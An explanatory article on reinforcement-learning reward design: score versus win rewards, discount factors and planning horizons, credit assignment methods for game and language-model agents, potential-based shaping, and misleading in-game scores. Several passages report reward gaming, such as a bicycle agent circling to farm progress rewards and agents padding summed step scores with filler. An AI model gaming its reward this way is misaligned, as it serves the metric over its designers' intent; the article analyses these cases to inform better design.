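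In a simple example analysed by the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, players choose how many coins to flip, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail. The expected score is zero whatever they do, so a reward equal to the score can't distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. A player who wants to win should stop flipping once far enough ahead and gamble heavily when behind. This strategy tends to produce narrow wins and bad losses, much like those of a Go program that plays only to win.

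### Learning from the score without chasing it

A win-or-loss reward gives the value function only one bit of information per game, and that bit is noisy because a single late mistake can reverse the result. The final score distinguishes a close loss from a hopeless one. It can also show which moves were better after the winner was clear, so KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning.

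The score contains more information than the result, but rewarding it can lead the program to pursue the wrong goal. A program rewarded for points may risk the game to get more of them, even when they don't help it win. This happens even in Go, where the score decides the winner, and the danger is greater in chess if the program is rewarded for material. Rewarding the margin is still better than rewarding only the win when the designer cares about the margin, for example when building a program that never wastes a point for someone who wants to practise endgames.

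KataGo gets some of the extra information more safely by predicting things it isn't rewarded for. During training, its network learns to predict the winner, the final score, and which player will own each point on the board. Suppose it loses a game because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show which part of the position it got wrong, but the ownership prediction has a large error in that corner, so the network needs fewer games to correct its judgment.

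Wu tested how much this helps by training a version of KataGo without the ownership and score predictions. In runs of about two days, this version took about 1.65 times as long as the full program to reach the same strength, the largest effect among the six features he removed one at a time. The test doesn't completely separate prediction from reward, because KataGo needs the score predictions to calculate its score utility. But the ownership predictions aren't used in that utility, so a network can learn from the details of a result without the program being rewarded for them.

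## How far ahead an agent is made to look

A Go program that gets a reward only for winning may have to wait a hundred moves or more for it. How much that reward affects the opening moves depends on the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent then maximises the *discounted return*

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The rule for choosing an action becomes r(s, a) + γV(s′). With γ = 0, the agent considers only its next reward. With γ = 1, as in AlphaZero's training, delay makes no difference.

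A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ). This is called the *effective horizon*, and it is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Discounting is gradual, so a reward at that distance still counts for a little over a third of its full value, while one five times as far away counts for less than 1%.

Discounting can reverse the choice between option A (1 point on each of ten turns) and option B (nothing for three turns, then 2 points a turn). At the start, A is worth (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) and B is worth 2(γ³ − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ). For γ below 1, B is worth more if

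2γ³ − γ¹⁰ > 1

which is true when γ is above about 0.835.

| γ | Effective horizon (turns) | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.46 | 4.05 |
| 0.835 | 6.1 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.51 | 7.61 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.56 | 13.18 |

### The point where more patience changes nothing

Above 0.835, changing γ changes the size of B's lead, but the agent still chooses B, so an agent with γ = 0.84 acts exactly like one with γ = 0.9999. Any task with a finite number of positions and actions has a threshold like this. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) calls it the *Blackwell discount factor*, after David Blackwell, who published the underlying result in 1962. The threshold depends on the task, and a designer usually doesn't know it in advance.

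Below the threshold, raising γ doesn't always improve the choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch yields a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch yields nothing, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². An agent goes left if γ is below about 0.28, right if it is between 0.28 and 0.72, and left again above that. In the middle range, the agent looks far enough ahead to choose the branch with the 50 but discounts the loss that follows too heavily.

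The threshold can also be very close to 1, especially if an agent can loop. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a task that takes two steps to finish, each costing 1. Instead of taking the second step, the agent can return to the start and receive a reward equal to γ. The agent loses a little on every loop, but looping forever has a discounted cost of 1, against 1 + γ for finishing. Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ may not help. But their example changes the reward whenever γ changes. If the reward for returning is fixed at 0.99, an agent with γ above about 0.997 finishes the task.

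### Planning with a model that is partly wrong

An agent that has to learn how its environment works may do better with a lower γ, and so a shorter horizon, than with γ as close to 1 as possible. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. γ_eval is part of the task and determines how good a policy really is, while γ is the one the agent plans with and can be smaller.

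In their analysis, the agent sees the result of each action in each position *n* times and uses the frequencies as its model. It then follows the policy that would be best if the model were exact. The *planning loss* is how much worse this policy is than the truly best one, measured in the real environment with γ_eval, from the starting position where the difference is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no more than

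R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n))

Here R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and rewards are never negative. |S| and |A| are the numbers of positions and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal in at least one environment with these rewards when the agent plans with γ.

The first term is the loss from not looking far enough ahead. Its fraction equals 1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ), the difference between the two effective horizons. If the task has a horizon of 100 steps and the agent plans with a horizon of 10, this term is 90 times R_max. The term is zero when γ equals γ_eval.

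The second term comes from errors in the model and grows with the square of the planning horizon, so doubling the horizon makes it at least four times as large. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, *n*, so the agent needs at least 16 times as much data to double its horizon without increasing this term.

The number of candidate policies, |Π|, also grows with γ. At γ = 0 the only candidate, barring ties, is to always take the largest immediate reward. With 10 positions and 2 actions, there are at least 256 candidates once γ is close enough to 1. The more candidates there are, the more likely one is to look best only because of a mistake in the model. This is a form of overfitting, as when a very flexible curve follows the noise in the data.

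As γ rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so their sum is often smallest at an intermediate γ. With more data, the second term matters less, so the best γ moves up towards γ_eval.

### Experiments on overfitting planners

Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 positions, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. On average, the best γ for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose as the agents got more data. That is a horizon of two or three steps in a task with a horizon of 100. But a short horizon does little harm in these environments, because each action leads at random to one of five positions and its effects soon fade. In a task with a long set-up, it would lose much more reward.

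The same thing happened when the model was correct but the agent could explore only part of it. Jiang and colleagues used UCT, a search that, like AlphaZero's, runs many simulations from the current position. They limited it to 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per move. At each limit, an intermediate search depth gave the best results, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

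*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with random environments and found the same pattern. It also found that the bound is too loose for choosing γ. The bound is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at γ = γ_eval with more than 900,000. In the experiments, however, an intermediate γ was already best with a few dozen short runs. The bound therefore explains why there is a trade-off, but a designer has to find the best γ by testing.

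One way to choose the planning discount factor γ is cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split the data, planned on a model built from one part, and scored the resulting policy on a model built from the rest, using γ_eval. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data they tried.

Arumugam and colleagues also had agents plan as if some of their future actions would be random. Like a shorter horizon, this keeps a planner from relying too much on its model, because it makes plans that depend on a long chain of exact moves less attractive. The results were almost a mirror image of those for γ. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and agents needed less of it as the data increased.

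How much an agent loses by using a short horizon also varies with the task. Lefebvre and Durand derive a bound on this loss that depends on how much the agent's actions affect which positions come next. For example, if a shop's recommendations today don't affect what customers want tomorrow, the shop loses nothing by considering only today's sales. Their results also suggest that a shorter horizon may help when an agent can't see everything relevant about its position.

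Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied agents that use what they learned from earlier tasks to improve their model of the next, related one. As such an agent faces more tasks, it can benefit from planning further ahead, even if it gets little data from each one.

### When a long horizon makes learning unstable

Long horizons also cause trouble for agents that learn a value function without building a model of their environment. Such an agent adjusts V(s) towards r + γV(s′), so any error in its estimate for the next position also affects the current one. If every estimate picks up a new error of 0.01 in the same direction, the errors can add up to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.999.

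In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using values of the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 1. They scored the agents on the plain sum of rewards over attempts of limited length, so γ = 1 matches the goal exactly. Yet performance was best at about 0.99. Agents trained with lower values were too short-sighted, while at higher values learning became unstable and the results got worse, which Tessler and Mannor attribute to noise in the learning process. This result comes from one task, so 0.99 is not a general limit.

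One proposal is to keep the discount factor γ low and change the reward to compensate. In one example, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, but only half a point per step while it stands in a puddle. With γ below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and scores −11, while the best route scores −6.5. The method compares attempts to learn a substitute reward, under which attempts with higher totals on the original reward also get higher discounted totals. On Hopper, this improved results for values of γ up to 0.99 but did not fix the instability above that.

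### OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon

In 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the program's steps. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) convert the effective horizon from steps to playing time at 0.133 seconds per step. They raised the horizon from 1 minute to 14 minutes during training.

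*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019), a study of whether the program forms plans, gives its high discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.999841. Even so, at the start of an hour-long game, a reward for winning at the end counts for only about 1.4% of its full value. OpenAI Five also received rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues considered these important for training.

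Each learning update reached back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The training system collected data in segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds, before each game finished, because by the end the data would have come from an outdated version of the program. Most segments therefore contained no information about who eventually won.

The value function made up for this. The final segment of a game includes the result, so the program learns how valuable the positions leading up to it were. An earlier segment doesn't include the result, so the program uses its own estimate of the last position's value in place of all the rewards still to come. If that position resembles ones that led to wins in other games, it gets a high value, and so do the positions and actions just before it. In later games, those earlier positions can raise the value of what came before them. Over many games,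 information about winning spreads back from the end to decisions made minutes earlier. Discounting has little effect on this process, since it reduces a reward by only about 4% over a whole segment.

This works only if the value function assigns high values to good positions. An agent gets no credit for picking up a key that opens a shortcut until its value function has learned to assign a higher value to holding the key.

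To see whether longer horizons helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled version trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried, though the gains shrank. But they later trained a new version from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, and it still won more than 98% of its games against the original. They concluded that the original's increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important.

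### Several horizons at once

OpenAI's engineers changed the horizon by hand, but an agent can also adjust its own. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed an early method, in which the agent learns how large its model's errors tend to be around each position and plans less far ahead where they are large.

More recent methods learn several value functions with different discount factors and combine them. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) gives the short-horizon estimates more weight at first and shifts towards the long-horizon ones as the agent becomes more confident about which action to take. The paper reports the largest improvements on tasks with delayed rewards. This follows the same logic as Jiang and colleagues' result, although an agent can be confident and wrong.

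Samiei and colleagues let the agent learn the weights instead. They first tested ten fixed discount factors in three grid tasks. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered rewards. Anything from 32 to 512 steps did well for reaching a distant goal while avoiding lava. A horizon of 128 steps was best in the last task, where the agent had to collect a jackpot before it disappeared and then pick up smaller rewards in four rooms.

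An agent then faced all three tasks in a row and adjusted the weights on its discount factors as it went. It scored between 36 and 40 points out of 40 throughout, about as well as the best fixed horizons. In the last task it always got the 36-point jackpot but collected the rest less reliably. In five of the ten runs it gave most weight to discount factors that did poorly when used alone. The method looks promising, but with so few runs on small grids, it is unproven for larger problems.

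In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small network to choose γ separately for each position, between 0.9 and 0.999. Adjusting γ to bring the value function's predictions closer to their targets, r + γV(s′), can reduce the error without teaching the agent anything about how far to look, because a lower γ makes the targets depend less on uncertain estimates of the future. When Wang and colleagues tried this, γ ended up at about 0.911 almost everywhere.

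The solution was to compare r + γV(s′) with a second estimate, which adds up the actual rewards over several steps and uses a separate discount factor. With this change, γ averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between positions as before. In a simulated walking task with a humanoid robot, the average score rose from 5,371 with a fixed γ of 0.99 to 6,908. Fixing γ at the network's learned average did worse, so the benefit didn't come only from finding a better fixed value.

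Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial in which an agent chose which coupons to offer about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. The agent with an adjustable γ brought in more orders per user than the standard one, while both spent almost the same share of sales on discounts. This is stronger evidence than most such methods have, although it covers only one business and one month.

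### Part of the goal or a tuning device

Researchers disagree about what the discount factor γ is for. In the traditional view, it is part of the task, so changing it changes which policy is best. Tessler and Mannor point out that designers now often adjust γ until training goes well, which can leave the agent solving a different problem from the intended one. For example, Khetarpal and colleagues note that researchers usually score agents on Atari video games by total points but train them with γ below 1.

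Wang and colleagues think the answer depends on the objective. If the designer really wants a discounted return, γ is part of the problem. If the designer wants the total, a γ below 1 is only a way to make learning more reliable, at the cost of some long-term accuracy. This seems right, and it fits the distinction that Jiang and colleagues draw between γ_eval and γ. (Some designers have another reason to shorten the horizon, even to γ = 0: they want to limit what an agent can plan.)

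Sometimes delay is itself undesirable. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) apply discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A correct answer earns less reward the more tokens (pieces of text) the model uses to reach it. They prove that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful reasoning on average. In tests on mathematics problems, the models wrote much shorter reasoning and were about as accurate as models trained without the discount.

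If the per-token discount factor γ is too low, the model gives up accuracy to shorten its reasoning. Suppose it can answer correctly 90% of the time with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, or 80% of the time with 500. The longer reasoning has the higher discounted return only if γ is above about 0.99992. At γ = 0.999, which gives a long horizon in many games, the shorter reasoning has about four times the discounted return of the longer.

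The final test should measure what the designer wants, whatever γ was used in training. If the designer wants the most total points in the ten-turn task but trains the agent with γ = 0.8, the agent will choose option A. That choice is correct by discounted return, so the mistake is visible only in the undiscounted totals.

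## Assigning delayed outcomes to earlier decisions

With γ = 1, a win on move 60 counts in full toward the return from move 1, but the agent still has to learn which of its 60 moves led to the win. The *credit assignment problem* is working out how much each decision contributed to a later reward.

Language-model agents face this credit-assignment problem on a larger scale. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, Zhang (2026) estimates that an attempt at SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, takes from 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If the reward depends only on whether the repair works, one wrong command on turn 3 can lose the reward for an attempt in which every other turn was sensible.

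### Waiting for the result or trusting an estimate

Many training methods credit a decision with its *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). *Q(s, a)* is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. *V(s)* is the policy's average return from that state, so the advantage is how much better the action is than that average. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

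The agent has to estimate the advantage from experience. It can wait until the end of the episode and subtract V(s) from the return it got. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over enough attempts it pushes the policy in the right direction even if the value function is wrong. But it is noisy, because each return also reflects luck and every later mistake.

Alternatively, the agent can *bootstrap*, relying on its own value estimate for the next position, as OpenAI Five did at the end of each segment:

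δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Only one step's randomness affects δ, so it is much less noisy, but any error in the value function now biases the credit. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider bias more harmful than noise. More data averages out noise, but a biased method can settle on a poor policy however much data it gets.

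Their method blends the two estimates with a number λ between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the current δ counts. With λ = 1, the value estimates for all later positions cancel out, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ).

Suppose the agent in Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's maze takes the key and the shortcut and gets a reward of 1 at the target, with γ = 1. Its value function gives 0.5 for the start, 0.4 once the agent has the key and 0.8 once the shortcut is open. The three δs are then −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2.

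| Credit for | Fetching the key | Opening the shortcut | Walking to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

This value function hasn't yet learned what a key is worth, so with λ = 0 the agent becomes less likely to fetch it. With λ = 0.5, the detour gets enough credit from later steps to look worthwhile. With λ = 1, it gets a credit of 0.5, but it would get the same credit if it had been a mistake and the agent had succeeded by luck.

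λ and γ both reduce the weight of later events, but they cause different errors. If the designer wants the total reward, γ < 1 biases the credit even when the value function is perfect, while λ < 1 does so only when the value function is wrong. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. With this method they taught simulated robots with two and four legs to run.

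### Paid for progress, never charged for retreat

Another approach is to add rewards that arrive sooner. A *sparse reward* comes only at the end of a task, and a *dense reward* comes at many steps along the way. Dense rewards make credit assignment easier, but they can change which policy is best.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

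Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each step in either direction loses 1 point, except the final step into the goal, which earns 100. An agent that starts at the far end and walks straight to the goal gets 97 points. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward step except the last, the direct route earns 106, but a step back followed by a step forward earns −1 + 2 = 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects an unlimited total.

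### Potentials and why they cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns each position a number, its *potential* Φ(s), and adds this reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ = 1, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the extra points.

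The general proof comes from adding up the extra rewards over an attempt of *T* steps, each with its discount:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. If the final position has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and that number depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. The same holds from any later position, so

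Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ includes the extra rewards. Every action available in a position loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. The equation holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the extra rewards is also nearly optimal without them.

For this to work, the potential must depend only on the position, and the extra rewards must use the same γ as the agent's return. If γ = 1, every attempt must also end eventually. Ng and colleagues prove that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs to know more about the task.

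The final position needs particular care. Suppose a chess agent gets a reward for winning, and the designer uses the material balance as the potential, again with γ = 1. The extra rewards are then just gains and losses of material. If the designer leaves the final potential at the material count, the agent has the same wrong incentive as one rewarded for material. If the final potential is zero, the last move takes the balance back. An agent that finishes 5 points ahead loses those 5 points, so over the whole game only the reward for winning affects which policy is best. (In Klassen's example, any potential at the goal would work, because every attempt ends there and gets the same constant.)

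### What a potential cannot fix

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly an agent will find one. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, though a designer who knew that function would not need to train the agent. With this potential, the best action in each position has a Q′ of zero and every other action has a negative Q′, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

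In practice, the potential is an approximation. Klassen describes a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. The potential is the negative of the estimated number of steps left, which is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A designer can also learn a potential from replayed games.

A bad potential can slow learning. With material as the potential, giving up a rook for a bishop loses the agent 2 points immediately, and it gets them back only at the end of the game. An agent that explores too little may stop trying such sacrifices before it discovers that some of them win. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting with the potential as an initial guess for the Q-values. The rewards can therefore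 speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good that guess is.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potentials with ordinary dense rewards on a humanoid robot and found that potentials shortened training only marginally. However, potentials were much less sensitive to how heavily the designer weighted each reward, which saves some tuning.

The guarantee also means that any fault in the original task remains. In the ten-turn example, an agent with γ = 0.8 prefers option A to option B under any potential, because adding a potential does not change its discounted preferences. Likewise, an agent rewarded for sending out broken parcels will keep sending them.

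Schulman and colleagues point out that in generalized advantage estimation, the temporal-difference error δ is exactly the shaped reward an agent would get with its own value function as the potential. The method sums these rewards with the steeper discount γλ, which doesn't match the γ in the potential formula, so the value estimates no longer cancel and errors in them affect the credit.

### One grade for a whole attempt

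Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models, estimates advantages with a value network, usually by Schulman and colleagues' method. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the value network takes up another 112 GB of memory during training. Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

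With GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times. The advantage of attempt *i*, which got reward Rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training discourages the good steps in a failed attempt as much as the step that caused the failure. This can average out, because good steps should appear more often in successful attempts, but it takes a lot of data. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

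Zhang cites a study in which agents trained this way fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions over and over.

### Fresh rollouts from the middle

Value networks may be bad at the finer credit assignment they are meant to provide. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested one on a 7-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve competition mathematics problems. They measured the value of a partial solution by having the model continue from it 256 times and counting how often the answer was correct. The network looked well trained by the usual statistical measure, but for most of training it picked the best of five possible next steps little more often than chance.

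VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts. At each reasoning step, the model writes nine new continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value. If 3 of 9 succeed before a step and 8 of 9 after it, the step gets a credit of 5/9, or about 0.56. Nine rollouts give an unbiased but rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.17. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

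With VinePPO's extra rollouts, each training iteration took up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one, which has 1.1 billion parameters. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and a third of the time on the smaller one. Nine rollouts per step worked better than one or three.

Returning to an earlier step is easy in mathematics, because the model only needs the text it had written so far. If an agent has edited files or used a website, those must be restored too, and Zhang notes that resetting such an environment can take seconds or minutes. AgentPRM, one of the methods in the survey, bootstraps from a learned value function instead. The AgentPRM paper reports that the method needs about an eighth as much data as labelling steps with rollouts.

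### Comparing actions from the same position

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps using attempts the agent has already made. Agents attempting the same task often return to the same position, such as a page of search results. GiGPO collects all the actions taken from that position and compares their discounted returns. It then adds this step-level advantage to the advantage for the whole attempt.

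In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the item. If a successful purchase earns 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.95, opening the right item one step before the purchase has a return of 0.95. Opening the wrong item two steps earlier has a return of 0.86, and going to the next page has a return of 0. These returns rank the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still scores above their average of 0.60 because the agent went on to buy the right one.

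Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of the same model on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that allows up to 50 steps. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
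| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The GiGPO figures are for a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The step-level comparison added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. Removing either the step-level or the attempt-level credit made the results clearly worse.

GiGPO suits these tasks because more than 65% of the ALFWorld positions came up more than once. If no position repeats, it works the same way as GRPO. Different positions can also look the same. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that stands empty-handed at the same countertop twice, but has already found and moved an object it needed by the second visit. Both visits have the same label, so the method compares the actions that follow as if the agent had the same work left to do each time.

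### Rewards for steps toward a solution

A *process reward* scores intermediate steps instead of only the final answer. In mathematics, a separate model can often learn to judge whether a step is correct. It is much harder to judge whether a web search was a good idea before seeing where it leads. (Some designers avoid outcomes altogether and reward an overseer's advance approval of each action.)

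Adding up the scores for each step can go wrong in much the same way as the bicycle's reward. Three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 total 1.9, more than the 1.8 for three steps scored 0.6 each, even though the step scored 0.1 is probably wrong. Adding safe filler steps also raises the total. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, values a position by the lowest score still to come, so high-scoring steps can't make up for a bad one.

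SPA-RL uses a small network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and credits each step with the change in that estimate. The network learns to make its final estimate match the actual outcome. The intermediate estimates cancel, as potentials do, so the credits add up to the outcome minus the initial estimate, and filler steps don't increase the total. IGPO credits each step with the change in the logarithm of the estimated probability of success. Its total depends on the final estimate, so an agent could gain by misleading the model that makes it.

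### Results on longer tasks

Finer-grained credit assignment helps more on some tasks than others. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2026) compared several methods under different limits on the agent's turns. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, GiGPO and exact step-by-step rewards both improved on GRPO, especially when turns were limited. Exact step-by-step rewards aren't available for tasks like BFCL, a test of using software tools. On BFCL, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO, and no better when turns were limited.

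They also examined what GRPO improves when it rewards only the final result. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model the same positions before and after training and compared its next actions. The trained model chose a better action than the untrained model in only 46.8% of positions in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Right after an error the researchers had inserted, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%. It also finished the coding task from such positions 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% before training. Rewarding the result therefore taught the model to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them, which is a serious drawback if a mistake can't be undone.

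Zhu and colleagues got more consistent results by varying the number of turns allowed during training. This raised success rates under both tight and generous turn limits and reduced the decline in the quality of individual steps.

Other methods try to train with fewer updates by focusing on the decisions that matter. CARL updates the model only on actions where its policy was most uncertain. According to Zhang, it matched full training with 72% fewer updates on the tasks its developers tried. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to importance, since an agent can be confident when it makes a decisive mistake.

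Zhang argues that these results can't support an overall ranking, because the studies use different models, tasks and amounts of computing. Of the 27 papers on agents that the survey checked in detail, only 9 reported repeated training runs. Most methods have been tested only on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often need 50 to 100 or more. Zhang expects precise credit assignment to be worthwhile on long tasks and making more attempts to work better on short ones, but found no study that systematically compared the two.

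## When the current score points to the wrong position

Assigning credit within a game requires some estimate of how good each intermediate position is, and the cheapest estimate is often the score on the screen. Liu and colleagues checked how often that score is misleading in chess and seven other games. If Y(s) is the average outcome of the replays from position *s*, two positions form a *scoreboard trap* when

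score(s₁) > score(s₂) and Y(s₁) < Y(s₂)

Each pair consists of two positions from different games at a similar stage, at most ten turns apart in Freeciv. Pairs with equal scores don't count. Neither do pairs whose average outcomes are too close, as in the chess test.

Suppose one Freeciv player has 30 points and another has 24. Eight replays from each position average 52 and 61 final points, respectively, with a combined standard error of 3. The difference of 9 is more than twice the error, so the pair counts. The pair is a trap because the player who is behind now can expect to finish with more points.

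| Game | Current score | Who finished the games | Replays per position | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | Tree search, 10% random moves | 100 | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | Bots that grab victory points | 48 | 14% |
| Chess | Material | Stockfish with some randomness | 20 | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the table | Random play | 100 | 18% |
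| Freeciv | In-game score | Built-in bots | 8 | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | One-move search, 10% random moves | 100 | 31% |
| Go (9×9) | Area, including komi | Tree search, 10% random moves | 100 | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | Two-move search with some randomness | 24 | 68% |

If the score were unrelated to the outcome, about half the pairs would be traps. Backgammon's share is far below that, probably because its score measures how far each player's pieces still have to travel, and the game is largely a race. In Othello, choosing the position with fewer discs would be right 68% of the time.

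### Why a lead in Othello is often bad

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it encloses a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. Whoever has the most discs at the end wins, so beginners tend to flip as many as they can. But every move must flip at least one opposing disc, so a player who has flipped nearly all the discs within reach has few legal moves left.

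British Othello's *3 frontiers and walls*, a lesson adapted from a book by Brian Rose, gives an example. White has nine legal moves and chooses the one that flips the most discs, which is nine. Seven of those discs border empty squares, where Black can now attack them. Black's legal moves rise from seven to seventeen, and after Black's reply White has only two, both of which give up a corner. Nobody can flip a disc in a corner, and it helps to protect the discs next to it, so White's temporary gain in discs gives Black a permanent advantage.

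An extra turn can leave the player who gets it worse off. In one opening position with Black to move, the program WZebra predicted that White would win by about 2 discs. With White to move in the same position, it predicted that White would lose by about 9.

### Early scores, late scores and longer games

In Freeciv, the trap rate falls from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 29% just before the middle and 8% in the last tenth. Many things that earn points, such as citizens and technologies, are still there a few turns later, so a score near the end is close to the final score. Early on, a player may have spent resources on growth that has not yet produced points.

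Other games follow different patterns. In chess the rate is 6% in the first tenth of the game, peaks at 21% in the third tenth, and ends at 2%. In Othello it stays above 60% for much of the game and drops to 33% at the end.

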